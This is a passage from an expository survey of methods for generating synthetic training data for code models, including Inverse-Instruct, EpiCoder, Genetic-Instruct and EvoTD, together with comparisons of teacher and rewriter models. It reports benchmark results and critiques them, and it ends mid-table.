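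For code, Wu and colleagues call the reverse approach Inverse-Instruct. They argue that models are better at describing code than at writing it. One of their models solved 62.4% of MBPP+ problems. The model then described the correct solutions, and GPT-4 wrote programs from the descriptions alone. Of those programs, 74.3% passed the tests. This comparison favours description, because GPT-4 is a better programmer than the model and because a description can go through the code line by line. But it shows that most of the descriptions were accurate enough to work from.

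Inverse-Instruct starts with the 110,000 evolved examples and a student that has already trained on them:

1. Keep the answers that contain code, and extract the first block of code from each. Later blocks are mostly tests or examples of use.
2. Have the student write ten different instructions for each piece of code.
3. Ask the student whether the code correctly answers each instruction. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and only the best of the ten instructions survives.
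4. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the resulting 90,363 pairs, and then on the original examples.

| Base model | HumanEval+, original data | With Inverse-Instruct | MBPP+, original data | With Inverse-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 68.9% | 72.0% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| CodeLlama-Python 13B | 70.7% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 73.2% | 76.8% | 67.5% | 69.0% |

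Each gain on HumanEval+ is only five or six problems, but all six comparisons show a gain, so the effect is probably real, though small. Tidier code doesn't explain it, because training on the extracted code with its old instructions left the first student at 68.9%.

Selection matters here too. Keeping the three best instructions for each piece of code instead of one lowered the HumanEval+ score to 67.1%, and keeping five lowered it to 65.2%. Both scores are worse than without the method. A second round, with the improved student model writing the instructions, brought no significant gain.

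Inverse-Instruct doesn't resolve the objection about the generator's habits, because GPT-4 wrote most of the code it starts from. The new pairs give the student new instructions for programs it has already seen. One could apply the procedure to code from GitHub instead, but the poor results with real comments and functions suggest that most of that code would need heavy filtering first.

### EpiCoder

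Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *EpiCoder* that problems based on code fragments stay close to the original code, and that fragments are hard to recombine. Their method first breaks code down into features, short labels such as "read YAML configuration file" or "dynamic programming", and then builds problems from new combinations of these features.

GPT-4o extracted about 5,000 features from a varied selection of 150,000 Python files. It arranged the features in a tree, with general ones near the root and specific ones at the ends. Given one part of the tree at a time, it then added more specific features below the existing ones and new ones beside them. After 9,000 such steps, the tree had 140,000 features.

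To make a problem, the program walks down the tree and picks features at random. Common features would dominate if it used their natural frequencies, so it flattens them. If feature i makes up a share pᵢ of its group, the program picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/t) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/t)

where t is a number that controls the flattening and the sum runs over the whole group. If two features have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, then t = 1 leaves them unchanged, while t = 2 gives 0.75 and 0.25.

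GPT-4o then chooses features that fit together and invents a situation that requires them. The program makes some features compulsory, because GPT-4o would otherwise keep choosing familiar ones. In one example, the compulsory feature was reading a YAML file, a common format for settings. GPT-4o added checking data and writing a CSV file, and left out an unrelated audio feature. The resulting task is to read a list of servers from a YAML file, discard incomplete or malformed entries, and write the rest to a CSV file for a daily report.

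GPT-4o also writes tests with each solution and corrects any solution that fails them. Its first program for the server task accepted 192.168.1.999 as a network address, although no part of such an address can be above 255. A test caught the error, and the second version checks the range.

The tree can also produce larger tasks, because selecting more features requires a larger program. Wang, Li and colleagues generated 380,000 tasks that need a single function and 53,000 that need several files.

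DeepSeek-Coder averaged 51.2% over several benchmarks when trained on 75,000 examples from EpiCoder, and 45.8% when trained on the same number from OSS-Instruct. The 5.4-point gap may have little to do with EpiCoder's use of features. EpiCoder's data came from GPT-4o, a much stronger generator than the ChatGPT that wrote the OSS-Instruct data, and OSS-Instruct has no step that tests and repairs solutions.

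It is also unclear how much of EpiCoder's variety comes from real code. GPT-4o added about 135,000 of the 140,000 features, so the method still relies partly on the model's own ideas. The tree at least makes the model generate ideas in many different areas. Wang, Li and colleagues report that their data contains more distinct features per example than OSS-Instruct's (8.5 against 5.5), but GPT-4o counted them, and data built from GPT-4o's features would probably score well on that measure.

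### Libraries the generator has never seen

All these methods rely on the generator to interpret the code it starts from correctly. This fails for a company's private code or a library released after the generator was trained. A fragment can suggest a topic, but the generator still has to write a correct solution using functions that weren't in its training data.

Documentation alone doesn't solve the problem. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the descriptions of exactly the library functions each task required. On one of their two benchmarks, this raised the score of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) only from 30.0% to 39.0%. In a typical error, a smaller model called a function with one argument, although the description it was given listed three.

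The same weakness affects generated data. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a library's full documentation and asked for 200 training examples, 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions, and 46% had obvious errors when run. Their method, PriCoder, therefore starts with simple tasks about individual functions and builds more complex tasks from them. It drops examples that fail a syntax check, generated tests or a final check of what the code does. Training on the remaining examples raised scores by 14 to 32 points, depending on the model, the benchmark and the number of attempts.

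Two other projects begin with a graph, a map of how the parts of a library are connected. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, extract it from the source code. The nodes are files, classes, functions and variables, and the links record which ones use which others. Their method, UCD-Training, first trains the student on the source code itself, with connected files next to each other. It then uses three kinds of generated examples:

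- questions about a single link in the graph, some of them about functions that don't exist;
- questions and programming tasks about functions that the library's own tests use together;
- the library's tests, which a model has rewritten as tasks to write a function.

The evaluation used four libraries newer than the models' training data. Qwen3-14B averaged 38.5% after UCD-Training and 12.4% after training on the same amount of OSS-Instruct data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model, averaged 21.4% when it could look up relevant code but had no extra training.

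UCD-Training differs from OSS-Instruct both in using the graph and in including written-out reasoning in its examples. The reasoning may explain much of the gap, since COTTON, another method that trains on reasoning, reached 31.3%. The extra training on source code explains little by itself, because the average was only about 9% when Ou and colleagues kept it but removed all the examples about the libraries.

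The second kind of example mattered most. Without it, the score on the one Python library fell from 55.2% to 25.5%. These examples depend on tests that the library's developers wrote, because those tests show which functions belong together. A library with few tests would presumably benefit much less.

*Knowledge-Graph-Driven Data Synthesis for Low-Resource Software Development* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2025) instead builds its graph from documentation for Huawei's operating system HarmonyOS. Of its 8,000 examples, 6,400 cover one part of the system at a time and 1,600 combine two or three. For the combinations, a search favours the parts where the generator gives the lowest probabilities to true facts, such as that a certain class has a certain method. It scores a fact with probability P as −log₂ P, so a probability of 1/8 scores 3 and a probability of 1/2 scores 1.

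Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 8.3% of a HarmonyOS benchmark without training, 10.2% after training on OSS-Instruct data and 25.0% after training on the graph data. These percentages are consistent with 9, 11 and 27 problems solved out of 108. OSS-Instruct used 19,070 fragments from the HarmonyOS documentation, so a shortage of fragments doesn't explain its small gain. A likelier reason is that the generator was given the relevant documentation when it wrote solutions for the graph data, but only a fragment for OSS-Instruct. The mix of examples also mattered, since training on the 6,400 simple examples alone gave 10.2% and training on the 1,600 combinations alone gave 9.3%.

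### Clean code and rarer languages

Methods that start from code depend on its quality. OSS-Instruct used code that other researchers had already filtered, and Inverse-Instruct needs code separated from the surrounding explanation. Filtering the generated examples matters more when the code is unfamiliar. When Ou and colleagues stopped checking generated problems and reference answers for misused functions, scores fell by 7 and 16 points on two of the libraries and by about 2 on the others.

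Rarer languages have less code to choose from, and the generator is likely to perform worse in them. OSS-Instruct used 5,000 files each for Rust, C++, PHP and Swift, but the student improved by 10.5 points in PHP, 6.3 in both C++ and Swift, and only 3.6 in Rust. After further training on GPT-4's evolved examples, its Rust score rose another 9.7 points. This suggests that ChatGPT's solutions may have been the main obstacle in Rust, and that the number of fragments was not.

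## Combining mutation and crossover in Genetic-Instruct

Genetic-Instruct applies the methods of Self-Instruct and Code Evol-Instruct to a single pool of programming tasks. Majumdar and colleagues at NVIDIA published the method in July 2024 and a revised version at a conference in July 2025. By then, they had generated more than 7.5 million examples with it.

### What the method takes from genetic algorithms

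A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as designs for an antenna. Mutation makes a new candidate by changing an existing one, and crossover makes one by combining parts of several. A fitness function scores each candidate, and selection lets those with high scores produce more of the next generation. According to *PathWise* (2026), when such an algorithm includes a language model, the model typically writes the new candidates while ordinary software scores and selects them. In Genetic-Instruct, a language model also scores the candidates.

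| Genetic algorithm | Genetic-Instruct |
|---|---|
| Population | The pool of instructions and their solutions |
| Mutation | A model rewrites one instruction |
| Crossover | A model sees three instructions and writes new ones |
| Fitness | A model judge answers yes or no |
| Selection | Accepted examples join the pool, and any of them can become a parent |
| Generation | A round |

The analogy is weakest for fitness and selection. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes a more standard design, which keeps a limited number of candidates and draws parents only from the top fifth, with probability proportional to fitness. If two candidates in that group score 0.9 and 0.3, the first becomes a parent three times as often. Genetic-Instruct gives every accepted example the same chance of becoming a parent and never discards one to make room for a better one.

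Selection may favour easy problems. The judge accepts an example if the code seems to solve the problem, which will happen more often when the problem is easy, and rewrites of an easy problem are probably fairly easy too. The pressure towards harder problems comes from the instructions in the mutation prompt.

Ranking the examples would be difficult anyway because, as Han, Liu and Huang (2025) point out in *Attributes as Textual Genes*, the value of a training example depends on the rest of the data. An antenna design, by contrast, can be judged on its own.

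Crossover is a loose term too. The crossover prompt contains three instructions and a request for a diverse set of programming tasks, but it doesn't tell the model to combine the three. It closely resembles the prompt for Code Alpaca, and even includes the same example of writing a program to load a file. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) argue that just showing several examples is a kind of crossover, because the model tends to write another that could have come from the same source. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026), the two operations differ only in the number of examples in the prompt, which is one for mutation and two for crossover. Genetic-Instruct distinguishes them more clearly, because its mutation prompt also specifies how to change the instruction.

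### The loop

Each pass through the loop works as follows:

1. The program chooses mutation or crossover for a whole batch, with equal probability.
2. It draws instructions at random from the pool. The same instruction can come up more than once.
3. For mutation, a model rewrites each instruction in one of the five ways from Code Evol-Instruct, chosen at random. For crossover, the model sees three instructions at a time and writes up to 20 new ones.
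4. A model writes a Python solution for each new instruction.
5. The program drops solutions that Python cannot parse. It does not run the code.
6. A model judge gives a short reason and then decides whether the solution answers the instruction.
7. Accepted examples join the pool.

The loop repeats until there are enough new examples. The program then removes near-duplicates and uses the remaining examples as the starting pool for the next round.

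In Majumdar and colleagues' experiments, the same model writes the instructions, solves them and judges the solutions, with a different prompt for each job. As in Self-Instruct, the prompts for new instructions leave out the old solutions, so a wrong solution can't affect later instructions.

Genetic-Instruct generates solutions at a temperature of 1.0, slightly higher than the 0.95 it uses for instructions. This is surprising because Self-Instruct and OSS-Instruct used no randomness for answers. The higher temperature probably leads to more wrong solutions, so the method depends heavily on its judge. A limit of 1,024 tokens per solution also rules out long programs.

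### Mutation and crossover with one seed

The following examples are invented, not output from Genetic-Instruct. Suppose the program draws the problem of finding the positions of two numbers in a list that sum to a target. If the mutation is the one about time and space limits, the model might write:

- Given a list of integers in ascending order and a target, return the indices of two numbers that sum to the target. Use only a constant amount of extra memory.

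The memory limit rules out the earlier fast solution, which stores the numbers it has already seen. But because the list is now in order, a program can start with the smallest and largest numbers and move inwards:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    i, j = 0, len(nums) - 1
    while i < j:
        total = nums[i] + nums[j]
        if total == target:
            return [i, j]
        if total < target:
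            i += 1
        else:
            j -= 1
```

For the list [3, 5, 8, 12] and the target 13, the program first tries 3 + 12, which is too large, then 3 + 8, which is too small, and then 5 + 8. It returns [1, 2]. If the judge accepts this solution, the new problem joins the pool alongside the old one.

For crossover, suppose the prompt shows the original problem together with two others. One is to convert a binary search tree (a branching structure that keeps its values in order) into a linked list, and the other is to check whether the brackets in a string match. The model's list of new tasks might include these two:

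- Given a binary search tree and a target, decide whether two values in the tree sum to the target.
- Given the start and end times of several meetings, find the smallest number of rooms that can hold them all.

The first combines two of the parents. The second resembles them only in sounding like an interview question. Both are already common interview questions. A real generator may well produce many such familiar problems, since its training data probably contains thousands of them, and neither the parser nor the judge checks whether a problem is original.

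### Seeds, colonies and batches

The published settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 512 interview-style programming problems |
| Colonies working in parallel | 20 |
| Sub-colonies in each colony | 10 |
| Instructions in a mutation batch | 100 |
| Prompts in a crossover batch | 10 |
| Examples in each crossover prompt | 3 |

The batch sizes differ because a mutation prompt produces one new instruction, while a crossover prompt produces about ten different instructions on average, so either kind of batch gives roughly 100 new instructions. With 200 sub-colonies running at once, a single pass through the loop produces about 20,000 instructions before filtering.

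A colony is a separate copy of the process with its own pool of examples. All 20 colonies start with the same seeds, grow independently, and merge at the end of the round. This lets them run on different computers with little communication. But two colonies can generate the same problem, so the program has to check for duplicates again after the merge.

The sub-colonies are meant to make the instructions more varied. Majumdar and colleagues found that large batches with a single operation produced many redundant instructions. Splitting a batch into ten smaller ones, each with its own randomly chosen operation, takes about the same amount of compute and produces fewer duplicates.

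With 512 seeds, 7.5 million examples come to about 14,600 per seed. Self-Instruct generated about 300 instructions per seed.

### Which examples can become parents

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about where parents come from during a round. According to the text, an accepted example can become a parent in the next batch, but the pseudocode draws parents from the seed set. The text is probably right, because the 2024 pseudocode adds accepted examples to the pool from which the next batch draws. Either way, new examples from one round can become parents in the next, because each round's output is the next round's seed set.

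This difference determines how far the data can move from the seeds. Suppose the first round's target is 500,000 examples, as in the 2024 pseudocode. Each of the 20 colonies then grows from 512 examples to about 25,500. If parents come only from the seeds, every new example is one step away from a seed. If they come from the whole pool, the average new example is three or four steps away by the end of the round, and some are much further.

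More steps allow more variety but also let errors accumulate, as in the later rounds of Code Evol-Instruct. Genetic-Instruct's judge may catch some of these errors, but the method lacks the safeguard that Self-Instruct gets from including hand-written seeds in every prompt. After a round of 500,000 instructions, the original seeds make up only 0.1% of Genetic-Instruct's merged pool.

Drawing parents only from the seeds has the opposite problem. With 512 seeds and five kinds of rewrite, only 2,560 different mutation prompts are possible. If half of the 500,000 examples came from mutation, each prompt would supply nearly 100 of them, and many would be close to identical. Crossover would produce fewer near-duplicates, because there are about 22 million ways to choose three seeds out of 512.

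### Results with more examples

Majumdar and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on increasing amounts of Genetic-Instruct data. The model's average benchmark score was about 45% before this training. With 3 million examples, the model scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own tuned version. Scores leveled off near 6 million examples.

The 2024 version has figures for smaller amounts, with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Python as the student:

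| Training examples | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 40.5% |
| 2,000 | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| 75,000 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| 250,000 | 47.6% | 54.6% |
| 405,000 | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| 900,000 | 48.2% | 56.4% |

On HumanEval+, the first 2,000 examples account for almost half of the total gain, while the last 650,000 help the model solve just one more problem. Some of the early gain may come from learning how to respond to a request, as with Self-Instruct. MBPP+ scores rise more steadily. Each student model trains on its dataset twice, so part of the advantage of larger datasets may come from the extra training steps.

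The choice of seeds doesn't seem to matter very much. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the interview problems with the 20,000 instructions of Code Alpaca and again generated about 400,000 examples, the student's score fell from 47.6% to 45.7% on HumanEval+ and from 55.9% to 53.4% on MBPP+. The drop on HumanEval+ is only three problems. They attribute the lower scores to Code Alpaca's simpler tasks, which is plausible, since having far more seeds evidently didn't compensate.

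### A single round from 1.46 million seeds

*OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used Genetic-Instruct very differently. The NVIDIA team, which overlaps with the original one, started with 25,443 problems from programming competitions and practice sites, then added 1.43 million instructions it had generated from real Python functions with OSS-Instruct. One round produced nearly 9 million new instructions, about six per seed. With so many seeds, the team had little need for long chains of rewrites.

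The team then removed every instruction that contained Python code because it found them very noisy. It traced most of them to a code-repair rewrite, presumably the one that adds a wrong solution to mislead the student. Researchers at the same company therefore discarded much of what one of the five mutations produced. About 5 million instructions remained after this step and decontamination.

Ahmad and colleagues also compared two sets of algorithmic seeds, generating 2.5 million examples from each. The smaller set was the LeetCode collection from the original Genetic-Instruct work, and the larger was their set of 25,443 problems. These are the scores of the two students:

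| Student | Test | Smaller seed set | Larger seed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval+ | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| | MBPP+ | 63.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| | MBPP+ | 71.4% | 72.2% |

The larger set has the higher score in all four rows, but by at most six problems on HumanEval+. It also has a different mix of problems, so its size may not explain the difference.

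On MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B outscored Meta's tuned version after training on only 500,000 of these examples, and it kept improving up to the full 5 million. Outscoring the same model took 3 million examples from the original Genetic-Instruct data. The two results used different tests and different generators, so the difference can't all be attributed to the extra seeds. Still, the number of generated examples is a poor guide to how much a student model will learn from them.

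### Crossover over named attributes

Han and colleagues tried to make crossover more literal with Genetic Prompt. The method generates data for tasks such as classifying news articles and identifying how a drug affects a protein, but not for programming. Its "genes" are named attributes of a text, such as its length, sentence structure or use of negation. A model suggests attributes for each task, and people choose among them.

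To make a new example, the program picks two parents and randomly divides the attributes into three groups. The new text should take the first group from one parent and the second from the other, while the model changes the third. In one example, the first parent reports preliminary evidence that a compound partially activates a protein, and the second states that Drug X strongly activates Receptor Y in nerve cells. The new text describes an investigation of Drug X and Receptor Y in nerve cells, with preliminary evidence of partial activation.

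The child contradicts its second parent, but this is harmless because the data only has to teach a student to recognize the kind of relation a sentence describes. But a programming problem has to be solvable, and it might not be if it took its input format from one parent and its time limit from the other.

Genetic Prompt also replaces fitness with distance. Each time, it pairs the two unused texts whose meanings differ the most, as measured by embeddings. Han and colleagues tested the parts of the method on eight datasets. Six of these use the same kind of score, and the averages over those six are:

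| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.0 |
| Parents chosen at random | 68.3 |
| No mutation | 65.8 |
| Words as genes instead of attributes | 55.0 |

The choice of genes matters most. The figure for removing mutation is misleading because one dataset of news sentences accounts for most of the drop. Without that dataset, the drop is about 2 points.

### Evolving the reasoning with the task

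In October 2025, Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, extended Genetic-Instruct so that each new task comes with a written chain of reasoning. Their version differs from the original in several ways:

- Crossover shows five tasks and asks for exactly one new task that merges elements of at least two. This is much closer to real crossover than asking for 20 diverse tasks.
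- The model that writes or rewrites a task also writes step-by-step reasoning for it. Another prompt then uses this reasoning to write the code.
- Each task gets three candidate solutions with tests. The program runs them in turn and keeps the first that passes its own tests. If none does, it drops the task.
- A model judge checks that the code solves the task and agrees with the reasoning.
- After every 200,000 accepted tasks, the program mixes them with the seed pool before it continues.

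New reasoning is necessary because a small change to a task can make the old reasoning wrong. In the two-numbers problem, for example, an explanation of why to store earlier numbers would no longer hold if the task limited memory.

The pipeline produced nearly 800,000 examples, though Abed and colleagues trained on at most 25,000. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 40.9% of HumanEval+ before this training, 49.4% after training on 5,000 examples and 51.8% after 25,000. Training on existing LeetCode problems raised its score only to 42.1%. CodeGemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, rose from 17.7% to 32.3% after training on 25,000 examples.

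These gains are large for so few examples, but evolution may not be the cause. The dataset also includes tasks from programming contests and web pages, and the reasoning and the tests could each explain part of the improvement. Abed and colleagues do not report results for a student model trained without the evolved tasks.

### Skills, sizes and structural changes

EvoTD, the method in *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses crossover and mutation for different purposes. It describes a task by the skills it needs, such as binary search, and by attributes that affect its complexity, such as input size or tree depth. Crossover searches for a combination of skills that no existing task has. Mutation keeps the skills and increases some of the attributes, producing ten variants of each task.

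Every task includes an executable program. The student model predicts the program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes the program from a description and examples. It is trained with reinforcement learning on its own attempts, not on written answers.

A new task must pass three checks. Its code has to run, it has to use the intended skill, and the current student has to solve it sometimes but not always. In symbols, the fitness of a task t is

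V(t) = v_exec(t) × v_skill(t) × v_learn(t)

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a single failure rejects the task. This is still a yes-or-no filter, but it measures something that Genetic-Instruct's judge ignores, which is whether the student has anything left to learn from the task. As the student improves, it starts to solve the easier tasks every time, and the filter rejects them.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with and without each operation. These are its average scores with one attempt per problem:

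| Training | Programming | Mathematics | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Full EvoTD | 52.8% | 40.2% | 45.2% |
| Without mutation | 52.7% | 38.1% | 43.9% |
| Without crossover | 53.1% | 38.6% | 44.4% |

Neither operation made a noticeable difference in programming, although all the generated tasks involve code. In mathematics, removing mutation lowered the score by about 2 points and removing crossover lowered it by about 1.6. Most of the improvement over the untrained model remains when either operation is removed, so it may come mainly from the supply of checked tasks at the right difficulty. Mutation made the tasks only slightly harder, lowering the student's success rate from 56.7% to 51.4%.

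Other researchers have changed the mutation prompt itself. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a prompt for mathematics problems that asks for a structurally different problem, not just a harder one. The model must choose one of five changes, shown here with invented versions of the two-numbers problem:

| Change | Possible new problem |
|---|---|
| Generalize | Find k numbers that sum to the target, for any given k |
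| Add an interacting condition | Find two numbers that sum to the target and have no common factor above 1 |
| Invert | Given the two indices and every number but one, find the missing number |
| Change the objective | Count the pairs that sum to the target |
| Swap in a related concept | Find two numbers whose product is the target |

Most of these need a different program, not just an extra condition in the old one. Even the seemingly trivial last change breaks the fast solution from Code Evol-Instruct. That program looks up the target minus the current number. For products, it would have to look up the target divided by the current number, and it would crash if the list contained a zero.

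## Choosing the model that writes the data

The generator can be the student model itself or a different model. In self-generation, a model trains on its own output, as GPT-3 did in the original Self-Instruct work. Most of the well-known datasets instead come from distillation, where another model writes at least the answers:

| Dataset or method | Generator | Student | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Self-generation |
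| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | An 11-billion-parameter open model | Distillation |
| Alpaca, Code Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA | Distillation |
| WizardLM | ChatGPT | LLaMA | Distillation |
| WizardCoder | ChatGPT | StarCoder, CodeLlama | Distillation |
| OSS-Instruct | ChatGPT | CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder | Distillation |
| Genetic-Instruct | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation |
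| Inverse-Instruct | GPT-4 for most of the code, the student for the new instructions | CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder | Both |

SelfCodeAlign, a later method for code, also uses self-generation.

Whether training counts as self-generation or distillation depends on the student as well as the data. Training LLaMA on the Self-Instruct data, for example, is distillation from GPT-3. Self-generation gives a model no new facts, so it mostly changes how the model uses the knowledge it already has. Distillation can also add knowledge, but researchers disagree about how much in practice.

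### How much the generator matters

Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs but used text-davinci-003 to write new answers. Training GPT-3 on the new answers raised its human ratings on the 252 user-oriented instructions by 10 points, or about 25 instructions, which is a little over twice the standard error. Since the tasks were the same, any real gain must come from the better answers.

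Luo and colleagues repeated Code Evol-Instruct with different models rewriting the instructions. These are the HumanEval scores of their two students:

| Rewriter | StarCoder 15B | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 34B | 55.5% | 70.1% |

GPT-4 solved 25 more HumanEval problems than GPT-3.5, but when it replaced GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, the smaller student solved only four more problems and the larger student only one more. With CodeLlama's data, the smaller student solved seven fewer problems than with GPT-3.5's, and the larger student five fewer. This drop can't all be attributed to the rewriting, because CodeLlama, after extra training on Code Alpaca, also wrote the answers. The smaller student trained on CodeLlama's data still solved 16 more problems than one trained only on the seeds.

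Majumdar and colleagues generated 1.5 million Genetic-Instruct examples with each of four open models. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and their "+" versions:

| Generator | Llama 3.1 8B as student | Qwen2.5 7B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.5% | 70.8% |

Qwen 7B did almost as well as Qwen 32B, and better than Mixtral 8x22B, which is many times larger. Using a smaller model could save a lot of money when generating millions of examples. But a poor generator can make the student much worse. The data from Mixtral 8x7B left the Llama student 10 points behind. In this experiment, each generator also judged its own solutions, so a weaker model probably made more mistakes and caught fewer of them.

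The Qwen student's score barely dropped when the smaller Mixtral wrote the data instead of the larger one, while the Llama student's score fell by 8 points. Perhaps mediocre solutions do less harm to a student that already programs well.

### Matching the generator to the student

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, studied which model should write the answers to general requests. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small student models on each set of answers. GPT models compared the students' responses with those of a GPT-4 baseline.

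The largest model in a family was often not the best teacher. Gemma-2-9B's answers worked better than Gemma-2-27B's for almost all the students, and Llama-3.1-70B was a better teacher than Llama-3.1-405B. The base model Gemma-2-2B learned most from its own tuned version, which is close to self-generation.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues explain this by the compatibility between teacher and student, comparing a very strong teacher to a college textbook in a primary school. They measure compatibility by the student's average loss on the teacher's answers before training. A high loss means that the student assigns low probability to many of the words, so the two are less compatible. Students also tended to learn more from models in their own family. The Genetic-Instruct results fit this pattern, because the advantage of Qwen 32B over Mixtral 8x22B as a teacher was 6 points for the Qwen student and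 only 2 for the Llama student.

However, these scores depend on which kinds of answers the GPT judges rate highly. In one comparison of seven teachers for a 4-billion-parameter student, GPT-4 came last, with an average score of 5.7% against 16.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judge gave lower scores because GPT-4's answers were shorter. If so, the teachers' scores differ partly because of style, and the ranking may not carry over to code, where tests don't measure style.

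### A student that outperformed its teacher

Wei and colleagues tried OSS-Instruct with a weaker teacher, having Mixtral 8x7B write 20,000 examples:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B before training | 34.1% | 45.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, the teacher | 39.6% | 47.4% |
| CodeLlama-Python 7B after training | 55.5% | 50.4% |

After training on data written by Mixtral, CodeLlama solved 26 more HumanEval+ problems than Mixtral did. Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training may activate abilities that CodeLlama gained in pretraining on a large amount of code, and the code fragments may help Mixtral write better solutions.

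Two other results suggest that instruction data mainly activates skills the student already has. CodeLlama scored 55.5% on HumanEval+ after training on 75,000 examples from ChatGPT, the same score as with data from Mixtral, which is much worse at programming. If the student mainly copied its teacher's skill, we would expect ChatGPT's data to produce a higher score. Training on other programming languages also improved CodeLlama's Python.

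The fragments are less obviously useful for writing solutions. The comment "Set degrees", for example, contains nothing about how to convert temperatures. A likelier advantage is that Mixtral can choose problems it can solve, whereas on HumanEval+ it has to attempt every problem it is given. Having Mixtral write problems without fragments would help separate these explanations, but Wei and colleagues don't report such a test.

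### Small models as rewriters

In December 2024, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, separated rewriting from answering. They had a small and a large model from the same family each rewrite the instructions of Alpaca, Code Alpaca and the GSM8K training set once, with the Evol-Instruct prompts in a fixed order. Qwen2.5-72B answered all the rewritten instructions, so the two versions of the data differed only in the rewriter. They then trained six students with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The students' average scores were:

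| Test | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying explicit requirements) | 34.2% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| GSM8K | 55.2% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.6% |
| HumanEval | 40.0% | 43.0% | 42.7% | 43.1% |
| MBPP | 32.0% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 32.5% |

The smaller rewriter is ahead in every row for both families, but its advantage in programming is doubtful. Most of the gap on MBPP comes from one student, Mistral-7B, which scored 6.0% and 1.8% with the large models' data. Scores that low suggest a formatting problem. Without Mistral, the gaps shrink to 0.1 and 0.7 points. On HumanEval, the average student solved about five more problems with the smaller Llama's data than with the larger one's, but the difference for Qwen was less than one problem.

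Hui and colleagues attribute the smaller models' advantage to overconfidence in large models. Llama-3.1-70B gave higher probabilities to its most likely next word than Llama-3.1-8B did, which they believe leads to a narrower range of instructions. If this were the main reason, more randomness should help the large model. But in a test with one student model, the small model's data gave better HumanEval scores at all six temperatures, including 0, where neither model samples randomly. The large model's data gave its lowest score at the highest temperature.

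A simpler explanation is that the small model changes more in each round. A model judge gave the Code Alpaca seeds an average difficulty score of 26. One rewrite by the large Llama raised this to 47, and one by the small Llama raised it to 59. When rewriting a request for health tips, the small model added that the person has no time to exercise and can't restrict their diet, while the large one required only that the tips be practical.

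Greater difficulty may not be the whole explanation. The small model's second round and the large model's third both had a difficulty score of 73, but the student trained on the small model's data solved nine more HumanEval problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

Larger changes become a problem in later rounds. By the third round, the judge rated nearly 70% of the small model's Alpaca rewrites as very hard, and the student trained on the corresponding programming data solved seven fewer HumanEval problems. A strong model wrote the answers in all these experiments, so the results support trying a small model for rewriting instructions, but not for writing the answers too.

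### Self-Instruct with small open models

Wang and colleagues expected Self-Instruct to work best with large models. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, tried to make it work with three small ones by adding reinforcement learning. Their method, published in May 2025, has three stages:

1. The model expands the 175 Self-Instruct seeds into 15,000 instructions, in the usual way.
2. The model practises writing inputs and answers, and automatic scores take the place of human feedback.
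3. The improved model writes an input and an answer for each instruction, and the original model trains on the results.

The reward for an example in stage 2 is

r = 0.0078 Rew − 0.4421 Und + 0.3212 Nat + 0.1520 Coh − 0.0274

Rew is the score from a small model that predicts human preferences. Und, Nat and Coh are another model's ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the text is. A higher Und rating lowers the reward, which seems odd for data meant to teach a model. Roy and colleagues adapted the formula from earlier work on selecting instruction data. No term directly measures whether an answer is correct. Training also subtracts a penalty, β log(π/π₀), to discourage the model from drifting too far from the original. Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the output.

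They compared the method with ordinary Self-Instruct on the 119 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, using ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Generator and student | Self-Instruct | REFINE-AF |
|---|---|---|
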